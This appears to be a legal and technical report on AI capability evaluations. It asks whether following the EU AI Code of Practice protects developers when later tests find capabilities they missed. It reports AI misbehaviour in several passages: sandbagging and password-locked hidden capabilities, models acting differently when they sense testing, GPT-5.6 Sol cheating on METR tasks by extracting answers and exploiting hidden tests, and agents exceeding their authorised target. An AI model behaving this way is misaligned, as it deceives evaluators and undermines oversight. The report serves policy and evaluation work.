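# Codes of practice and standards as a defence when later tests contradict an AI developer's results

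## What a code of practice or a standard can prove about an AI model

Codes of practice and technical standards describe in detail how a company can meet a duty that a statute states only broadly. Regulators have long relied on them for cars, building materials and workplace safety. They now also use them for general-purpose AI models, the most capable of which might help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. The companies that train such models (developers, or "providers" in the EU's AI Act) test them for dangerous capabilities before release. Testing methods keep improving, so later testers sometimes find a capability that the developer had reported as absent. The legal question is then whether having followed the code should protect the developer from a penalty.

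Independent experts prepared the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which was published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, calls the Code an "adequate voluntary tool" for showing compliance with the AI Act and says that signing it will give developers more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance. Twenty-one companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

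Suppose a developer following an approved code tests whether its new model can break into computer networks unaided. It gives the model a series of tasks, with the same fixed amount of computing for each, and the model fails most of them. The developer honestly reports a capability below the level of concern and releases the model. Six months later, before anyone has been harmed, outside testers set the same tasks with more computing, which lets the model work longer and try more often, and they find the capability above that level.

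### What a negative result shows

Elicitation means drawing out what a trained model can do. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK's AI Security Institute lists common techniques: prompts that encourage the model to plan or split up a task, tools such as a command line, many attempts from which the tester picks the best, and a scaffold (software that guides the model through repeated rounds of work). The institute cites research estimating that the gains are comparable to those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Under-elicitation is testing that shows less than the model can do, and one of its simplest causes is too small a budget.

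A test score depends on both the model and the test procedure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that changing the elicitation procedure or the scoring rule changes the score even when the model stays the same. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, states that a capability claim that does not describe the elicitation used is only a claim about a test configuration.

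Completing a task proves that a model can do it, but a failure may be due to either the model's lack of ability or poor testing. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can establish a lower limit on a model's capabilities but not an upper one, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything the model can do. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, whose success rate on one class of software flaw rose from 5% to 71% when testers gave it a better scaffold. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise holds that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

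Kaur thinks that this pessimism can go too far. Write $q_1$ for the chance that a test procedure brings out the harm when the model is dangerous, and $q_0$ for the chance that it does so when the model poses an acceptable risk. If $n$ independent runs all come up empty, the result multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, a single empty run cuts the odds to a ninth of their previous value, which is real evidence. A run here is a whole expert campaign, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt builds on the last. A fixed list of prompts gives much weaker evidence when the harm is rare. Kaur compares a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts with one that does so once in 2,000. After 520 clean prompts, the odds fall only to 0.77 of their previous value, which is almost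 no evidence, and the more dangerous model would produce no harmful output on the whole list 59% of the time.

Much therefore depends on $q_1$. To estimate it, a tester needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the capability and tested with the same procedure. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their tests detect the capability in them. The developer in the hypothetical could have first tested a control model with the same fixed budget. If that test found the capability, the later "not found" result deserves some weight. Without a control, the budget may have been too small to find the capability in any model.

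The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. A regulator that considers releasing a dangerous model a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and that starts from even odds that the model is dangerous, should want a clean result to cut those odds a hundredfold. On Kaur's figures, distinguishing a model from one with half its harm rate to that standard takes 915 prompts if the harm appears once in 100 prompts, and about 92,000 if it appears once in 10,000. A code that fixes the number of test prompts therefore also fixes how much doubt remains at release, whether or not its drafters intended it to.

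### Why a later test can disagree

The outside testers may have reached a different result for any of five reasons, and the developer is much more to blame for some than for others.

A later test may use a better method that did not exist when the developer ran its own tests. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, refers to numerous cases in which testers drew out latent capabilities, sometimes long after a model's release. It is hard to blame a developer for not using a technique that nobody had invented, but the developer may still have to act once the technique appears.

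The developer may also have left an existing method unused because of cost, haste or ignorance. The hypothetical looks like such a case at first, since the outside testers used no cleverer method and only spent more. Developers can also miss tests that would have cost much less. The *Singapore Consensus* describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a problem discovered only after release. This was arguably more a failure of safeguards than a hidden capability, but the gap in testing was of the same kind.

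When later tests contradict a developer's results, fault depends on what a competent tester would have done. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks signatories to elicit a model's capabilities with methods that are at least state of the art and at least match what the relevant misusers could manage. By that measure, a testing budget that any criminal group could exceed is too small, but one that only a state could exceed may be adequate, unless the developer's own risk scenario includes states.

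Sometimes the developer has changed the system since release by training the model further, connecting it to new tools, or allowing it more computing per answer. The original and later test results can then both be correct, because they describe different systems. But a developer can foresee some of these changes, and Samwald and colleagues expect signatories to test with the kind of tools and scaffolding that users will probably have.

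The model may also have performed below its ability during the developer's test, which researchers call sandbagging when the model does so strategically. *The Elicitation Game* shows that hiding ability is technically possible, using models deliberately trained to reveal certain capabilities only when given a password. Further training can reveal some hidden skills, but Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this works for skills beyond human ability, for which no one can supply training examples. Sandbagging also weakens the positive control, because a control model that cooperates with the test leads the tester to overestimate how well the test would work on a model that does not.

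The later test may also be wrong. A faulty scoring program can pass failed attempts, or the solutions may have been in the model's training data. Kaur weights a reproduced positive finding at $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the procedure's false-positive probability. At 5%, the finding multiplies the odds that the capability exists by 20, but at 50% it only doubles them. An authority that accepted every alarming result without checking it would penalise some developers whose original results were right.

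A score alone does not show which explanation is correct, and more than one may be. To check whether changes after release explain the difference, someone has to run the later method on the version that the developer first released. If that version also shows the capability, those changes cannot be the full explanation. This check is possible only if the developer still has the old version and a full record of the original tests.

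### Grades of legal protection

If the later finding holds up, the developer may still get credit for having followed the code, but the strength of that credit can vary widely. The table lists the possibilities from weakest to strongest.

| Grade | Effect of having followed the code | Result in the hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| One piece of evidence | The authority weighs it along with everything else | The developer may still lose on every point |
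| Mitigating factor | The infringement stands, but the fine is lower | The developer pays less |
| Rebuttable presumption | The authority assumes compliance until someone proves the contrary | The developer wins unless the proof is good enough |
| Deemed compliance | Following the code counts as meeting the duty | The developer has met its testing duty, whatever the later test found |
| Immunity | No penalty follows even from a proven breach | The developer pays nothing, if it has met the conditions |

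This order is approximate. Good evidence can persuade an authority to drop a case, which a mitigating factor never does, but the authority may also find the evidence unconvincing.

People often confuse the legal effect of a code with that of a standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the EU Code offers a "presumption of conformity", but EU law uses that term for the effect of harmonised standards (technical standards written at the Commission's request). Samwald and colleagues claim less for the Code, saying that adherence to it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

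"Safe harbour" is an even looser term. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), it may mean either a reduced penalty or immunity for companies that discover violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exclusions for certain serious or bad-faith cases. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a US proposal, would ideally give participating developers a full safe harbour against lawsuits over harm from users' misuse of their models. It also suggests an alternative in which full protection ends at a set amount of harm, for example $500 million of property damage. Above that amount, the developer would have only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection.

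The effect of any presumption depends on what the authority has to presume. A presumption that the developer took reasonable care can still hold after the later finding in the hypothetical, because careful testers miss things. A presumption that the model meets the legal requirements is easier to rebut, because the finding is direct evidence about the model.

### Fines, corrective orders and fault

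A fine punishes the developer's conduct, while a corrective order addresses the model's current state by requiring the developer to fix, restrict, withdraw or recall it. An authority could accept that the developer in the hypothetical tested properly, impose no fine, and still order the developer to restrict the model, because the developer's diligence doesn't change the danger to the public. A defence that blocked such orders would keep a dangerous model on the market because of an outdated test.

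The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives the same starting date for model recalls. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about safety and independent evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Incorrect or misleading answers can bring separate fines. A developer that tells the office "our model lacks this capability" therefore arguably takes a bigger risk than one that writes "our method did not find it at this budget", even if both fully followed the code.

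Legal rules also differ in whether they require fault. Under liability without fault, a claimant or authority need only show, for example, that a product was defective and caused harm. Following a code is then no defence unless the law expressly makes it one. Under a negligence rule, the court asks whether the developer took reasonable care, and whether it followed the code is directly relevant.

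Following common practice does not always prove that a developer took reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 US decision that a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care because the boat lacked a working radio receiver, although this was common practice. The English *Bolam* rule is more favourable to professionals. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies it to AI, so that a developer has a defence if it follows a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts and that stands up to "logical scrutiny". A fixed test budget with no reasoning behind it might well fail that scrutiny, no matter how many companies had adopted it.

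A code can also count against a developer. Under the US doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety regulation that exists to prevent the type of harm that occurred is itself negligence. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) would apply this to AI by giving each mandatory test record an expiry date. A company that kept running its system after that date without a new assessment, or after a monitoring alarm, would be in breach whether or not it had acted reasonably. One precedent is the aircraft airworthiness certificate, which stays effective only while the owner keeps up the maintenance. In the hypothetical, the developer's protection would have had a fixed term from the start, and the dispute would be over whether six months fell within it.

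### How a capability finding changes a developer's duties

Apart from any penalty, a later finding can change the developer's duties. The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, its class for the most capable models. A model is presumed to belong to this class if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter explained that the definition centres on risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Evidence of what a model can do may therefore affect which rules apply to it.

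Capability also determines which safeguards a model needs within the class. Under the Code, signatories define risk tiers by what a model can do, state which safeguards each tier would need, and leave a safety margin for under-elicitation. The "level of concern" in the hypothetical would be the border of such a tier. If the outside testers are right, the model has spent six months on the market with safeguards meant for a weaker model, whether or not anyone was at fault.

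A low score can also exempt a model from some requirements. The Code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one that anybody can download. A model that scores no higher than a "safe reference model", and meets some further conditions, needs no independent external evaluation before release. If the reference model later loses that status, the signatory has six months to find another one or complete the assessments it skipped. A later finding about a reference model can therefore reopen the approval of other models that nobody has retested.

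## AI capability results that changed with the test method

Over the past year, several testers have scored the same AI model under two procedures and published both results. Most of their tests measure mathematics, puzzle games or software work rather than dangerous capabilities, but they show how much a score can change with the procedure.

### Steps of an elicitation experiment

A gap between two results means little if one of the testers was careless. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote its protocol for elicitation experiments as a checklist, because current methods were inconsistent and often carried over poorly from one model or task to the next. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) draws on that protocol and adds detail for outside evaluators. The network's ten members include the EU,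 the UK and the US. Taken together, the two documents describe roughly these steps:

1. Choose a baseline to measure improvement against, decide how to analyse the results, and run a small pilot.
2. Split the test tasks into three sets with no overlap: two to five tasks for trying things out by hand, about 70–80% for tuning, and about 20–30% for the final evaluation.
3. Read what the model did on the first few tasks and fix gross failures, such as misread instructions, formatting errors or tools that it uses badly.
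4. Vary the prompts, tools, scaffold and reasoning effort on the tuning set. Record each change, the reason for it and its effect.
5. Run the final setup on the evaluation set, with several trials per task, and report the uncertainty.
6. Keep the full logs, the model version and every setting, and report the techniques that failed along with those that worked.

The split in step 2 guards against overstated scores. A tester who tries fifty prompts on the same tasks used for the reported score will probably find one that suits those tasks by luck. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. An outside tester who made it could report a capability above the level of concern when the true level was below it, so the protocol protects developers as well as the public.

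Neither document specifies how much computing is enough. The network leaves open whether versions of an evaluation that use fewer resources count as good practice, and it refers readers elsewhere for the problems of testing models that act over many steps, like the one in the hypothetical. A developer could follow every step above with a fixed amount of computing and still not know whether it was enough.

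### What a larger budget found

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised. Each model had one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, so a wrong proof has almost no chance of passing. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

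The research group Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, then made further attempts with the same version of Astra, mostly to see what else it could solve. These attempts had larger budgets and varied setups. Across all attempts Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
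| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every success on the last three problems cost more than the original limit. The budget per attempt was only part of the difficulty, because a well-funded attempt can still fail by chance. If Astra's real chance of solving problem 571 is one in three, three such attempts will all fail about 30% of the time. Two runs can also get the same score by solving different sets of problems. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an earlier comparison on a different set of problems, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems in total. In each run, the model therefore missed two problems that it solved in the other.

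Of the five possible reasons for a later finding, this case fits an existing method left unused because of cost, which is also the most likely reading of the hypothetical. This doesn't mean the first tester was at fault. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, and most of the extra spending produced no solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom count 172 completed attempts on 56 other problems without a solution. Nobody could have known beforehand which problems a bigger budget would help solve. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) keeps Astra's official score at 3% because the extra attempts did not follow the fixed protocol.

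The first run also undercounted Astra's spending. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the test software used those of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra cost about twice as much, and attempts that stopped at the supposed $300 limit had used $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated each attempt's cost from its token counts (tokens are the small units of text that developers charge for) and struck out a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405. Without that correction, the official score would have been three problems instead of two. The recalculation couldn't fully undo the error, because Astra had planned its work around a display that overstated its remaining budget.

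Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that humans or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, and that many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. A solution by a person or another system is no evidence that the tested version of Astra could have found it. An authority would have to distinguish such solutions from a later finding about the model that the developer released.

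### What different test software found

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, has two of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's score on each, at several levels of reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model thinks before acting):

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
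|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, for $38,166 | 98.0%, for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2%, for $49,791 | 96.7%, for $23,457 |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. Spending explains little of the gap, because the higher-scoring harness also cost less.

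Most of the difference comes from memory. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it uses compaction to replace older material with a summary when the conversation grows long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect in July for GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and it dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

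ARC Prize had a good reason to use the plainer Standard harness: it treats every company's models alike, which arguably makes it the fairer test for comparing them. But a safety test needs to measure what users can get the model to do, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex already use both settings. A developer that tested for a dangerous capability only on the Standard harness would have tested a weaker system than its customers had. It too would have left an existing method unused, this time without any saving. If the developer had added the two settings only after release, the gap would instead have come from a change to the system.

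OpenAI wanted the higher score here, so it had good reason to look for settings that lowered its model's score. When a test measures a dangerous capability, the developer has the opposite incentive, because a high score brings extra safeguards and delay. An outside tester might then have to find the two settings.

Careful readers can miss a difference in harness, the software that runs a model during a test. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the scores came from different harnesses. TNW had itself printed the comparison. An authority that compared a developer's score with a later one from a different harness would mistake a change of software for a newly discovered capability.

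A better-known scaffold does not always raise a model's score. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared its default scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had built for software engineering with their own models (METR, 2026). It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Neither product seemed to beat METR's defaults for the two models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The size of a scaffold's effect therefore depends on the model and the task, and a tester may have to try a second scaffold to measure it.

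### What counts as a success

Two testers can also have identical runs in front of them and reach different results. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, it detected cheating more often than for any public model it had evaluated with the same basic harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon under three scoring rules:

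| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range that METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting a cheat as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task if it had found no shortcut. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it never did. Leaving it out removes the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model.

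If a later tester counted the cheats as successes and reported a horizon of 270 hours, the result would mostly reflect a fault in the later test. It is less clear how to count cheating when the test concerns hacking. A model that breaks into the scoring software has failed the set task, but it has also shown some of the ability that the test was meant to detect. A code would need to include a rule for such cases before testing starts, since afterwards each side can choose the rule that suits it.

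### Errors in later tests

METR's own figures show how an honest, experienced tester can overstate a capability. To estimate a time horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In a simplified form, the chance that the model completes a task of length $t$ is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026 the fitting procedure also penalised large values of $\beta$, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, most of the data lie on tasks shorter than $h$, and a flatter curve through those points takes longer to fall to 50%. Suppose that a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks. With $\beta=1.5$ the curve puts its horizon at about 10 hours, and with $\beta=1$ at 16 hours. According to METR (2026), removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons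 of recent models by up to 20%.

Other choices affect the results more, and they are not mistakes. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes on all its tasks, but at 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks alone. If a code set its level of concern at ten hours, the model would be above it on one reasonable analysis and below it on the other. METR also recalculated the horizon after replacing all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved, because the changed data allowed a steeper curve.

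The tasks add more doubt. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, to 31. Only five of those 31 have measured human times, and the rest rely on estimates. METR also warns against treating a horizon as precise. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A later estimate of 15 hours would be about three times as long but still within that interval.

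Faulty tests can also miss a capability. Adamczewski and Bloom note that two problems were removed from another Epoch benchmark of unsolved problems in July 2026 because the checking programs might not have recognised correct solutions. Their own benchmark avoids that fault by requiring proofs in Lean, whose strict checking makes a success very trustworthy. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model may find a valid argument and then fail to write it in Lean, where a proof can be enormously longer. For one Erdős problem that an OpenAI model resolved, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines.

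### Outside evaluators and developers' negative findings

The gaps described so far are differences between test protocols, and most involve skills that no safety rule restricts. None overturned a regulatory finding or a developer's published claim that a model lacked a dangerous capability. Published outside reviews of OpenAI's models come closer to the scenario in which later tests contradict a developer's results.

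OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR reviewed the most capable of the three and concluded that it did not meet the "Critical" threshold. "Critical" is the higher level, so METR's conclusion is compatible with OpenAI's stronger claim but does not confirm it. METR had called the time horizon unreliable, so it based its judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

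METR's evaluation was also not fully independent, because OpenAI had to approve the text before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A developer that could veto an evaluator's reports would have little reason to fear a later finding from that evaluator.

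An imprecise measurement can still support a judgement about risk. METR considered an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a low-risk improvement on its predecessors, although its estimated time horizon ranged from 75 to 350 minutes. A wide range matters less when even its upper end is well below the level of concern.

Some published negative results concern a model's behaviour rather than its ability. OpenAI reports that, in a test built after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. As with Kaur's clean prompts, the strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs, and Astra might still go beyond its target on different tasks.

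None of the testers above attributes a gap to a model deliberately underperforming, but they could easily have missed it. The International Network warns that a model's behaviour may change when it notices signs that it is being tested, and that it can notice them without saying so. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. If a model does underperform deliberately, a larger budget or a better harness may not reveal its full capability, and two competent tests could produce the same score even though it is too low.

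### How far two competent tests can differ

The gaps range from almost nothing, in METR's comparison of scaffolds, to a factor of about 24 between the lowest and highest time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. Factors from different tests are only roughly comparable, since a percentage cannot exceed 100 and a time horizon has no ceiling. Even so, they give some idea of how large the safety margin for under-elicitation would have to be. A margin of two would have covered METR's correction, the difference between its results on all tasks and on private tasks, and the difference between the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses at maximum effort. It would have been too small for the Erdős problems, where the number of solutions rose by a factor of 2.5, and for ARC-AGI-3 at low effort, where the score rose more than fivefold.

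The largest gaps came from differences in budgets, memory settings and scoring rules, all of which the first tester could have changed at the time. A developer could therefore learn a good deal about the uncertainty in its results by repeating a test before release with one of these changed. This need not be prohibitively expensive. At maximum effort on ARC-AGI-3, the run that scored 98.6% cost about $8,800 less than the one that scored 62.7%.

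## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Under two provisions of the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models "may rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Article 53(4) covers the duties of every such developer, such as documentation and copyright. Article 55(2) covers the extra duties for models with systemic risk: state-of-the-art evaluation, reduction of systemic risks, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Complying with a harmonised standard gives a developer a presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers. A developer that follows neither an approved code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

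### What following the Code proves

A right to rely on a code is weaker than a presumption, which holds until someone proves otherwise. A developer that relies on a code offers its adherence as evidence, and the Commission decides whether that evidence is sufficient.

CSET and others who attribute a presumption of conformity to the Code are therefore mistaken. Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity". Recitals explain a law and are not binding by themselves, but this one agrees with the wording of the articles.

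The Code's drafters, Samwald and colleagues, also wrote that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The one presumption they included concerns company organisation. A signatory is presumed to have met the Code's measure on internal responsibilities if it fills all the roles listed there, for example by giving risk oversight to a board committee and making an executive outside product development responsible for monitoring risk. The Code has no equivalent presumption for model evaluations.

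As a defence, following the Code is much closer to one piece of evidence than to full immunity. The evidence is strong, though, because the Commission itself has declared the Code adequate. To penalise a developer that had done everything in the Code, the Commission would have to explain what else the Act required.

### What counts as an approved code

The Commission gave its opinion on the Code on 1 August 2025. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the opinion confirmed that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. Digital Policy Alert reports that the AI Board, which represents the member states, also found it adequate. Both bodies assessed the Code's twelve commitments, not any developer's tests.

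The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) described this step as the Code's "formal approval", which was imprecise at the time. Article 56(6) of the original Act provided for an assessment of adequacy and separately allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding legal measure that would have given the code general validity across the EU. The opinion was only an assessment of adequacy, so a strict reader could have argued that no approved code existed and that even signatories had to show alternative adequate means of compliance.

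The Omnibus removed the Commission's option to approve a code by implementing act. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, takes "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. The Omnibus left Articles 53 and 55 unchanged, so Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code although the approval procedure has gone. Under Recital 41, developers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate", which suggests that "approved" now means this. On that reading, the Code counts as approved. The recital refers to Article 54(2), apparently a slip for 55(2), since Article 54 deals with developers' authorised representatives.

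The assessment can change, because the Commission must keep monitoring whether codes achieve their objectives. If later testers repeatedly found dangerous capabilities that signatories had missed, this would be evidence against the Code as well as the signatories.

### Who signed and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 companies among the first signatories. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. xAI therefore has to show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties.

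Meta announced before the Code took effect that it would not sign. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a weak source because it is a copy of a Wikipedia article.

The number of signatures is a poor guide to how many developers the safety chapter affects. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting say they assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk duties. Other companies may also sign the chapter, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

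According to the same FAQ, signatories will receive "increased trust" from the Commission. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that companies that decline to sign will not get the legal certainty that signatories do. In practice, this certainty means that a signatory can point to methods the Commission has already found adequate. Meta could run the same tests and offer them as its alternative means, but it would have to explain why they were sufficient. Signing does little for a developer that does not keep its commitments.

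A model's release date also affects when the AI Office can enforce the rules, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), enforcement starts one year after that date for new models and two years after it for existing ones. The AI Office therefore can't enforce the rules for a model that was already on the market until August 2027, even if a test produces an alarming finding before then.

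### What the Code requires of a test

The Code does not prescribe a particular test, benchmark, number of runs or computing budget for finding a dangerous capability. The developer in the hypothetical chose its own fixed budget, so to defend the result it has to show that this choice met the Code's general requirements.

The main requirement is that evaluations be at least "state of the art". Samwald and colleagues define this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond "best practice", the methods that developers of systemic-risk models accept as best at a given time. A method that every large developer uses may therefore still fall short. This standard is stricter than the English *Bolam* rule, under which accepted professional practice can be a defence.

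A recital in the Code allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. A simple test of hacking ability may be enough for a model that can barely write a working program, but would not be enough for one close to the level of concern.

Under Appendix 3.2, signatories must use elicitation techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk that the model deceives the testers, for example by sandbagging. The suggested methods are adjusting the computing power available during the test, the scaffold and the tools, prompt engineering, and further training. At a minimum, testers must match what relevant misusers could do and how customers will probably use the model.

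Taken literally, "minimise" would require endless testing, since one more run always reduces the risk a little. The Code limits this through its principle of proportionality, under which the degree of scrutiny should match the systemic risk. A developer whose model fails even the easiest tasks can stop sooner than one whose model narrowly misses the level of concern.

The Code is more concrete about resources:

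- Testing teams need enough time, and 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- The computing budget has to allow for sufficiently long runs, parallel runs and repeats.
- Engineers should inspect the results for software bugs and refusals that make the model look weaker than it is.
- Testers need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

The Code also suggests running evaluations several times under different conditions to show that the results are valid. A single fixed budget for every task, as in the hypothetical, is hard to reconcile with any of this guidance.

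The Code requires testers to match the abilities of misusers but does not quantify those abilities. Its security rules define one type of attacker as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. That definition covers people trying to break into the developer's own systems, but an authority looking for a benchmark might reasonably ask why a developer expected such a group to attack its servers but not to spend as much on eliciting its model's hacking skills.

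Even a good test does not settle whether the risk is acceptable, because the developer's safety margin must also account for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This phrase seems to cover the gaps between results from different test methods on ARC-AGI-3 and the Erdős problems. A developer that knew of such gaps and left almost no margin would have trouble justifying its decision to accept the risk, even if it had used the best available test.

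### What developers report about elicitation

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared eight developers' published reports with Appendix 3.2. The reports cover models from 2025, so the comparison may not reflect current practice.

| Developer and model | Elicitation reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible computing limits, scaffolds, tools, prompts revised after failures, and a version without the usual refusals |
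| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Up to 12 attempts per task in some cyber tests, tools, scaffolds and custom training |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scaffolds, tools, varied prompts, and 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Not mentioned |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Not mentioned |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not mentioned |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned |

The three developers that described their elicitation have all signed the whole Code. Of the other five, only xAI has signed the safety chapter. This does not show that signing led to better testing, because the three may have tested this way anyway.

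A developer may also have used methods that are "not mentioned" in its public documents. The Code requires it to describe its elicitation in detail in the Model Report, which it gives the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. The public may see only a summary, so the AI Office could know much more about xAI's methods than the institute did. Even the more open developers leave gaps in the public record. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for instance, did not specify which evaluations used scaffolds or custom training, so an outsider could not tell whether a particular negative result came from a well-elicited model.

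### Requirements for external evaluators

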